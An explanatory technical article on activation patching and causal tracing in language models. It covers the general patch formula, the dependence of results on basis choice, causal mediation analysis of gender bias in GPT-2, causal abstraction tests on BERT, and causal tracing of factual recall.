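# Activation patching and causal tracing: copying activations between runs, and the coordinates in which it is done

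## Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. The experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites some of its intermediate values with values saved from a run on another input, lets the computation continue and measures how the output changes. Most of its users work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out what it computes, and they apply it mainly to language models. Inspecting an internal value can show that it contains some information, and patching tests whether the rest of the network uses that information.

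Researchers began using the method to study language models around 2020. The basic operation has hardly changed since, but researchers have gone from overwriting whole vectors and single neurons to overwriting trained subspaces and, by 2026, directions that each stand for a single word in the vocabulary.

### What there is to copy

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models. One version of Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which describes a browser tool for patching experiments. The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates in turn. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this changing vector at a token position the residual stream. Each layer adds its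 output to the stream rather than replacing it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions, only from earlier ones to later ones. The heads in a layer work independently, each in a space of often 64 or 128 dimensions, and their outputs are added together. The MLP processes each position separately, passing its vector through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has coordinates. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives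 the probabilities for the next token.

Both kinds of component read from the residual stream through one matrix multiplication and write their output to it through another. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this linear structure, the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If you rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The architecture therefore gives no more reason to treat the seventeenth coordinate of the residual stream as a meaningful unit than any other direction in the space.

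### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with an example about two landmarks that also appear in many other papers.

1. In the source run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the base run the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome", and the experimenter notes the output.
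3. In the patched run the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one site the saved value from the source run takes the place of the value that the model has just computed. A site is a layer, a token position and a component. Everything before the site stays as it was in the base run, and the model recomputes everything after it.

If the patched run outputs "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer in that context. Lincroft and colleagues show that copying the layer-20 residual stream at "Tower" into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

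Whether the answer flips is a coarse measure, so most experiments use a graded one, such as the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the patch's change in logit difference by the gap between the source run and the base run, so 0 means the patch has no effect and 1 means it fully restores the source run's value.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two cautions that apply to any result of this kind. First, a residual-stream vector from layer 20 of the source run already includes the output of every earlier layer on the Eiffel Tower prompt, so a successful patch there does not show that layer 20 is where the model looks up the city. Second, a patch carries over only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and both state the location of a landmark, so patching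 between them cannot show where the model represents either of those facts. To find the part that handles language, one would patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro", and to find the part that selects which attribute to recall, one would compare "in the city of" with "in the country of".

### One operation under several names

The procedure has half a dozen names. Research on causal abstraction, which asks whether a network implements a given algorithm, calls it an interchange intervention. The terms "base" and "source" also come from that research. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, treat "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as equivalent. Researchers who trace circuits usually call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted" instead. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour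 under study, and either prompt can supply the activations.

| Name in the literature | Source run | Base run |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | any input | any other input |
| Denoising; causal tracing in the wide sense | clean prompt | corrupted prompt |
| Causal tracing in the narrow sense | clean prompt | clean prompt with noise added to its token vectors |
| Noising; resample ablation | corrupted prompt, or another input drawn at random | clean prompt |
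| Zero ablation and mean ablation | none: zeros, or an average over a dataset | clean prompt |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name causal tracing because it has two senses. They also warn that swapping the roles of the prompts can change the result. Suppose component C is active only when both A and B are. Copying only A from the clean run into the corrupted run then has no effect, because B still has its corrupted value, but copying the corrupted A into the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, copying the clean A into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, and copying the corrupted A into the clean run has no effect.

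*The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network, and the average activation may be one that the network never produces. Experimenters sometimes choose a source input that should leave the output unchanged. In causal scrubbing, a way of testing a proposed explanation, an experimenter who believes that a component detects even numbers copies its activation from a run on a different even number and expects the output to stay the same, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains.

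### The general patch

Let h_b be the activation vector at the site in the base run and h_s the vector at the same site in the source run. The patches discussed so far, and most of the later ones, replace h_b by

h_b + Π(h_s − h_b),

where Π is a matrix that selects which part of the difference to bring over. Whatever Π leaves out keeps its base-run value. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, write a patch in almost this form, and list an attention head's output space, an MLP direction and a learned feature direction among the things that the matrix can pick out.

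For the whole state, Π is the identity matrix and the result is simply h_s. This is whole-state patching.

For single neurons, Π is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen neurons and zeros elsewhere. The same kind of mask works for the coordinates of any vector. An example in the 2024 paper on the software library *pyvene* runs GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" and replaces only dimensions 10 to 12 of the first MLP layer's output, at one token, with their values from "The capital of Italy is".

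To patch one attention head, h is best defined as the concatenated outputs of all heads in the layer, and Π as the mask that selects that head's block. In the residual stream, several components can write to the same directions, so projecting onto the directions available to one head would also copy the other components' contributions.

For a subspace, Π is PPᵀ, where the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same step as replacing the base vector's projection onto the subspace with the source vector's projection. Experimenters may fix the subspace in advance or train it, as in distributed alignment search.

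*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for patching in changed coordinates that covers all four cases. The formula multiplies both activations by an invertible matrix W, exchanges the chosen coordinates, and multiplies the result by the inverse of W. In the notation above, Π = W⁻¹DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The formula gives neuron patching when W is the identity and an orthogonal subspace patch when W is a rotation. W can also be an invertible matrix that isn't a rotation, and then the axes of the new coordinates need not be perpendicular.

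### Reading along one direction, writing along another

When Π brings over a single coordinate, the patch becomes

h_b + v aᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The inner product aᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the amount by which the two runs differ along a. The patch multiplies v by this number and adds the result to the base activation, so a is the reading direction and v is the writing direction. If a and v come from a change of coordinates W, then a is a row of W, v is the matching column of W⁻¹, and aᵀv = 1. This last equality means that the patched activation has the same inner product with a as the source activation.

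Orthogonal subspace patching sets a = v, so it reads and writes along the same direction. For a single direction, the formula in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) projects the two activations onto a unit vector and adds the difference between the projections back along that vector. The vectors for reading and writing can also differ. An MLP neuron's input and output weights, for example, usually point in different directions. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting models by editing their activations, includes a variant with separate matrices for reading and writing, but that variant learns its edit and copies nothing from a source run.

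A patch along one direction can fail because the two runs hardly differ along a, leaving little to copy, or because the later layers don't respond to a change along v. If the output depends linearly on the activation with gradient w, the patch changes it by (wᵀv)(aᵀ(h_s − h_b)), which is zero if either factor is zero. Makelov and colleagues state the same two requirements, that the direction correlates with the concept and that it can change the output, but they use a single vector for both a and v.

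### A worked example

In a small example, a site has only two coordinates, with h_b = (1, 0) in the base run and h_s = (3, 2) in the source run. The activations differ by h_s − h_b = (2, 2), but the output z = h₁ − h₂ is 1 in both runs. Every row of the table applies the general patch with a = v, except the first, where Π is the identity.

| Part copied from the source run | Patched activation | z | Change in z |
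|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| first axis, (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | +2 |
| second axis, (0, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | −2 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| direction (1, −1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who patches each of the two neurons separately concludes that both matter and that they work against each other. A colleague who patches along the diagonals of the same plane finds that neither direction matters. The runs differ only along (1, 1)/√2, but the output responds only to (1, −1)/√2. Each neuron axis is an equal mixture of these two diagonals, so patching one neuron also shifts the activation along (1, −1)/√2, which changes the output.

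Patching along a unit vector at angle φ to the first axis changes z by 2 cos 2φ, and patching along the perpendicular vector changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The two changes always sum to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that in real networks, to first order, the effects along any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space sum to the whole-state effect. This rule determines the total but not each direction's share of it.

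Allowing the writing direction v to differ from the reading direction a makes still more patches possible. If a is still the first neuron, (1, 0), the amount read is always 2. Writing along (1, 0) changes z by +2, as before. Writing along (1, 1) gives (3, 2) and a change of 0. Writing along (1, −1) gives (3, −2) and a change of +4, more than any orthogonal patch can reach in this example. In all three cases the first neuron ends up with its source value of 3. What "everything else unchanged" means depends on v, since a different quantity stays at its base value in each case: h₂ in the first, h₁ − h₂ in the second, and h₁ + h₂ in the third.

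Several of these patched activations, such as (3, 0) and (3, −2), occur in neither run. Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes a set of natural activations can have, swapping single coordinates between its members will eventually produce a point outside the set.

A badly chosen basis can also hide structure in a network. Geiger and colleagues build a tiny linear network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with a hidden layer that rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. Copying the first hidden neuron from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives an output of about −0.26, which counts as false. An algorithm that stores its two arguments separately would output true after the same exchange, so an experimenter would conclude that the network does not work that way. But if the hidden coordinates are rotated back by 20 degrees before the exchange, the network's output matches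 the algorithm's every time. Geiger and colleagues call the negative result "spurious" because the choice of basis was arbitrary.

Patching the whole state avoids this difficulty because the identity matrix is the same in every basis. Patching only part of it requires choosing a projection Π, and the residual stream has no default choice. A researcher might report that a direction carries a concept because patching it changed the output, or that a part is irrelevant because patching it had no effect. In either case, it is unclear how much of the finding comes from copying values between runs and how much from the coordinates used to split them.

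## Neurons and attention heads as mediators

Two groups began patching language models in 2020 to answer different questions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, asked how much of a model's gender bias passes through each of its neurons and attention heads. They took their definitions from the statistics of medical treatments. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, asked whether a model that draws correct inferences does so by a particular algorithm. The groups also differed in how much of an activation vector they copied between runs.

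### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works.

Let x₀ stand for no treatment and x₁ for treatment. Z(x) is the mediator's value under x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome when the treatment is x and the mediator is z. Each effect in the table is an average over the population.

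| Effect | Definition | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)) | source run minus base run |
| Natural direct | Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)) | source prompt with the site held at its base value, minus base run |
| Natural indirect | Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)) | base prompt with the site set to its source value, minus base run |

Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen value z in both conditions, such as one aspirin a day for everyone. It has no indirect counterpart, because holding the aspirin constant blocks the path through aspirin, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct path. Pearl therefore defines the indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment.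 Robins and Greenland had already defined such effects in 1992 and called them "pure", as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts, and Pearl renamed them "natural".

These quantities are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig and colleagues point out that a trained network doesn't have this problem. The experimenter can run it on the same sentence under any intervention and measure every term in the table.

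The direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when given a drug, and need both to be cured. The drug's total effect is then 1, but its direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and its indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. If either one alone would cure the patient, the direct, indirect and total effects are all 1.

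The reason is easiest to see by placing the patched run between the other two:

total effect = (patched run − base run) + (source run − patched run).

The first bracket is the indirect effect. The second is a direct effect with the mediator at its source value, whereas the natural direct effect keeps the mediator at its base value. If Y = ax + bz + cxz, and x and z both go from 0 to 1, the total effect is a + b + c, the natural direct effect is a, and the indirect effect is b. Neither includes the interaction term c. In a linear system c is zero, so the two effects sum to the total.

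### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities a language model gave to "he" and "she" as the next word. Their bias measure y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, so an unbiased model would score 1. The source prompt replaces the profession with a gendered word that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

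In their example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after the nurse prompt, so y is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. They define an effect as the proportional change in y, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they run the nurse prompt, set that neuron at the word "nurse" to its value at "man" in the other run, and compute the proportional change in y.

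The experiments on attention heads needed longer sentences. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" makes sense if "she" is the farmer. The source prompt replaces "she" with "he". Here the patch overwrites a head's attention weights, which set how much the head takes from each earlier word, but leaves the vectors that the head mixes at their base-run values.

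The professions dataset combines 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The sentences used to study attention heads come from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. The main models were five sizes of GPT-2.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 12 × 12 | 0.07 | 0.12 | |
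| GPT-2 distilled | 6 × 12 | 0.12 | 130.86 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 0.25 | 112.28 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 | 0.77 | 115.95 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 | 0.75 | 96.86 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 1.05 | 225.22 | 2.9 |

The Winobias column leaves out sentences with a negative total effect, and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this filter keeps 87 of 160 sentences and raises the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The effects for attention heads were therefore measured on sentences that the researchers selected for showing the bias.

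### How concentrated the effects were

There are too many possible groups of heads to test them all, so Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. One ranks heads by their individual indirect effects and takes the top k. The other, a greedy method, starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the head that most raises the group's joint effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the greedy method chose were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other candidate.

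The greedy method required too much computation for neurons, so they were ranked and added in sets of 96. About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of those were in layer 0 (the word embeddings) or layer 1. This concentration in the early layers follows partly from the design. The two prompts differ in a single word, so copying the whole layer-0 vector at that word is equivalent to replacing the word in the prompt, and it must reproduce the total effect.

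The attention head results carried over to Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT-large, which fills in masked words, whether the effects looked sparse depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. The layer profile for neurons did not carry over well. In Transformer-XL, the neuron effects rose through the first third of the layers.

A group of heads or neurons can match the full effect even if many components outside it matter. Many of the remaining heads and neurons have effects in the opposite direction, so a group that leaves them out can reach the total with fewer members.

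Vig and colleagues also conclude that neurons act in synergy, since the single-neuron effects in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0 while all neurons together have an effect of 112.3. The distilled model's figures are 6.8 and 130.9. This comparison depends heavily on the scale. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so contributions that add in the logit difference multiply in the ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply it by 1.05¹⁰⁰, for an effect of about 130. Interaction between neurons may contribute to the gap, but the gap alone can't establish that it does.

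The effects of patching attention heads separately summed to nearly the effect of patching them together, with gaps of 0.7% to 11.3%, and the direct and indirect effects summed approximately to the total effect. Vig and colleagues call this surprising in such a nonlinear model. They tested the condition behind it, that patching a head changes y by the same amount under either prompt. A line fitted to the values for all heads and sentences had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. However, the additivity may be due to the small size of the effects, since any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes. In every trained GPT-2 model, the total effect on Winobias is more than a hundred times smaller than on the professions.

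### Testing for a variable in an algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts started with a stated algorithm and asked whether a network's internal state behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. They wrote 2,678 examples in which the sentences differ by one noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence entails the first.

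A short algorithm solves every example. It stores the relation between the two nouns (which one is broader) in a variable called *lexrel*. If the sentences contain "not", it returns the reverse of *lexrel*; otherwise it returns *lexrel*. Under this algorithm, replacing the value of *lexrel* in one example with its value from another should flip the answer if the two values differ and leave it unchanged if they agree.

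The network, BERT, was first trained on a standard inference dataset. It then got 94.4% of the examples without negation right, but only 2.2% of those with negation. Further training on some of the negated examples raised its accuracy to 90.0% on negated examples with nouns that it had not seen under negation. The question was whether the further-trained BERT had anything that works like *lexrel*.

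They considered 36 sites, 12 layers at each of three tokens (the two nouns and the marker at the start of the input). Testing every pair of examples at every site would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they first ran a random sample. It pointed to layer 3 at the second sentence's noun, and they ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps at that site. They then searched for sets of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer that the algorithm predicts. They also required some swaps in each set to change the output, since a site with no influence would otherwise pass whenever every example in the set had the same value of *lexrel*.

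The search found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each pair had passed independently with probability 1/2, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. This rules out pure chance, but it is a weak baseline because real swaps share sentences and vectors. The largest set covers less than 4% of the data and only 13 of the 69 narrower terms. Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore claim that BERT "at least partially" embeds the algorithm. They add that larger sets may exist, that BERT may store the relation at different sites for different inputs, and that swapping whole vectors may be too coarse.

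### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues gave this kind of test a formal basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some site L and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. With S taken from (4, 5, 6), it returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network passes the test if copying the activations at L from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) also gives 12, and if the network and the algorithm agree in this way for every pair of inputs. If the network passes for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each intervention on a variable has a matching intervention on a part of the network.

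Such a test requires more than a large effect. Consider a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by computing 3 + 4 in one neuron and 5 + 2 in another. Both neurons contribute 7 to the output, so a method that gives each component a single score can't distinguish them. Copying in activations from a run with a different first number can, because only the first neuron's activation differs between the two runs.

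A mediator must also do more than hold information that a probe, a classifier trained to read information out of activations, can recover. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network with three hidden neurons that hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output depends only on the second. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but replacing that neuron's activation with one from another run never changes the output.

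Their main experiment used sentence pairs with quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results up a tree. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest version of the task, against 46.3% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. For each phrase in the tree, they ran a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set on which the network and the algorithm agreed. These sets were sizeable for almost all phrases in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. Probes for the relation between the two object phrases succeeded at nearly every site, but swaps succeeded at only a few, the best in layer 4.

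The match was again partial. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the same task and proposed training BERT with interchange interventions until it fully represents these relations.

### What makes a neuron a natural unit

In the formal definition of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a set of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two sets. The experiments did not require choosing neurons within a site, because they swapped the whole vector there. Vig and colleagues patched individual neurons, defining a neuron as one entry of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. They therefore assumed that it makes sense to patch the entries of that vector one at a time.

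One argument for patching an MLP along its neurons' axes is that rotating the hidden layer changes what the MLP computes. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so that it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Adjusting the matrices on either side can undo the effect of reordering the neurons, but generally not the effect of rotating the hidden layer. This is some reason to treat neurons as natural units, though it doesn't guarantee that each one stands for a single concept.

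The residual stream has no such step, and Elhage and colleagues argue that it lacks a privileged basis. The neurons in the GPT-2 experiments are coordinates of the residual stream, not the neurons in the middle of the MLP, where σ acts. Vig and colleagues noticed that neurons with the same index in successive layers often had similar effects, and offered the residual connections as one explanation. This is a sign that the axes persist from layer to layer, but any other set of axes would too, because each layer adds to the same vector.

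A head computes attention weights from inner products between projected token vectors. If you rotate the residual stream and adjust the head's matrices to match, every weight stays unchanged. So, unlike the finding about 4% of neurons, the finding about 10 of 144 heads doesn't depend on a choice of axes within the residual stream.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that four neurons, with activations h, are all 0 in the base run and all 1 in the source run. Suppose also that a concept lies along the direction u = (½, ½, ½, ½), and that later layers depend on h only through m = uᵀh. Then m is 0 in the base run and 2 in the source run.

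If the output is m itself, patching any one of the four neurons raises it by ½, a quarter of the full effect. If the concept were spread evenly over the 768 entries of a vector in GPT-2 small, patching any one entry would produce only 1/768 of the effect, and no entry would stand out.

If the output is instead m − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, patching one neuron gives m = ½ and patching two gives m = 1, so the output is 0 either way. An experimenter who ranked neurons by individual effect would rank these four the same as neurons that do nothing, and would miss the concept entirely. Under both output rules, a single patch along u gives the full effect.

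Single neurons can also have large effects when the whole state has none, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, where the effects had opposite signs. With many coordinates, a few of those with positive effects can together match the total effect in almost any basis. So the finding that a small share of neurons matched the full effect in GPT-2 is only weak evidence that the model stores gender along those neurons' axes. Repeating the selection after a random rotation of the vectors would be a fairer test.

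Swapping whole vectors avoids these errors but also copies everything else in the vector. At BERT's layer 3, the vector that might carry *lexrel* also carries the identity of the noun, so a swap may fail because it changes the noun too. Geiger, Richardson and Potts suggested swapping individual units instead, which would bring back the problem of axes. Causal tracing, the next method to appear, still copied whole vectors. Distributed alignment search later addressed the problem of axes by learning which subspace to swap.

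## Causal tracing and the restoration of whole hidden states

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact. The method needs only one prompt, because the base run uses the same words as the source run, with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Their map of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an unexpected peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. They used this result to choose which weights to edit to change a fact. Later tests found a similar peak in several newer models, and showed that its height, and sometimes its position, depends on the kind of corruption, the score and the number of layers restored at once.

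### The procedure

Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the source run the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at every layer and token.
2. In the base run the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the vector of each subject token before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
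3. In the patched run the same noise is present, but at one layer and one token the saved hidden state replaces the noisy one.

The total and indirect effects are differences in the probability of the right answer. Repeating the patch at every layer and token gives a map of indirect effects for the prompt.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise per prompt. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the source run and 8.5% in the base run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

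### An early site and a late site

The strongest effects occurred at two sites. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. An effect there was expected because the model computes its prediction from the final vector at that token, so restoring this vector must restore the prediction completely. The early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers, was the new finding.

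| What the patch restores in GPT-2 XL | Token | Layer of the peak | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden state | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| ten adjacent MLP outputs | last of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| ten adjacent attention outputs | last of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| ten adjacent attention outputs | last of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 |

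The last figure follows from a restored probability of 16.5%. The 8.7 in the first row is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the same state, which would be a gain of 6.5 points.

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive hidden states are at "Mitsubishi", and the word "Electric" hardly matters. For "Windows Media Player", they are at "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, they are at "Madame".

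The MLP result suggested that the MLPs carry out the recall at the early site. To test this, Meng and colleagues again restored a hidden state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their base-run values so that the restored state could not change them. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of it. A clean state in a low layer therefore seems to help only through its effect on the MLPs above it, and by the upper layers that computation is complete.

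The test itself causes some decline in the low layers, because restoring a lower state leaves more MLPs above it adding outputs computed from a noisy name. The control is therefore important. Holding the attention outputs, instead of the MLP outputs, at their base-run values produced no such transition between low and high layers.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs read a representation of the subject and output its known properties, which attention in higher layers copies to the end of the prompt. They found similar maps in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token.

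### Which coordinates the map uses

Restoring a whole hidden state doesn't require choosing axes inside the vector. Neither does adding Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, because rotation doesn't change its distribution. The average map is therefore the same in every rotated basis. Meng and colleagues also tried noise that does depend on the axes, drawing each coordinate uniformly from a fixed range, and obtained a similar map with smaller effects.

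The map depends on how the experimenter divides the network into layers, token positions and modules. Restoring a hidden state replaces everything in the stream at that point, including the noise, whereas restoring an MLP's output replaces only one term of the sum and leaves the noise in the stream. So the effects of 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention are not shares of the 8.7 points for the hidden state, although they happen to add up to nearly that amount.

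Experimenters can also restore hidden states at several positions together. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) traces how an analyst's presentation affects a model's numerical estimate by restoring whole regions of the text, such as the analyst's numeric claim, at each of 64 layers.

The size of the window also affects the results. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiments, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

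The probability scale could produce such a gap without any interaction between layers. Suppose that the right answer starts at a probability of 8.5% and that restoring any one of five layers adds 0.3 to its logit. Restoring one layer then raises the probability by 2.6 points, so the five separate gains sum to 13.2 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 20.9 points, 1.58 times that sum. But Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with the logit difference too, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They suggest that restoring a window also keeps corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and that several layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone. Whatever the cause, a peak plotted at layer 17 shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

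Some newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace a layer's MLP with many smaller networks, the experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject and restored whole mixture-of-experts blocks at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, and restoring one of its 128 experts accounted for about half of that. In Mixtral-8x7B, restoring the block in layer 19 raised it by 0.46, but restoring the expert they selected there raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active expert did on average. Restoring the two experts that the model had used worked better than restoring other pairs. Restoring a whole block cannot distinguish these cases, so finding a block that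 restores a fact does not establish that any one expert inside it is responsible.

### Noise or another prompt

The usual alternative to noise is token substitution, in which the base prompt names another subject of the same kind. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They restored five adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with substitution, whichever score they used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

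This difference does not hold for every task. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, substitution gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

One likely reason for the gap is that the two corruptions remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple still gives the model a famous landmark, so the patch restores only what distinguishes the two. Noise can also remove the information that the subject is a landmark, or even a name, and restoring a clean state brings that back too. The noise map therefore reflects where the model carries this more general information, as well as where it looks up the city.

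Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occurred in training. Their evidence comes from running GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". A few attention heads copy the name they attend to into the output. On normal prompts, these heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer becomes "John", and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. If noise is added to the second "John" instead, the heads divide their attention, 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

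The damage from noise also limits what a patch can repair. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which normally steer the copying heads, recovered the full logit difference under substitution (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 under noise. One first-layer head that earlier work had found to help with the task appeared harmful under noise.

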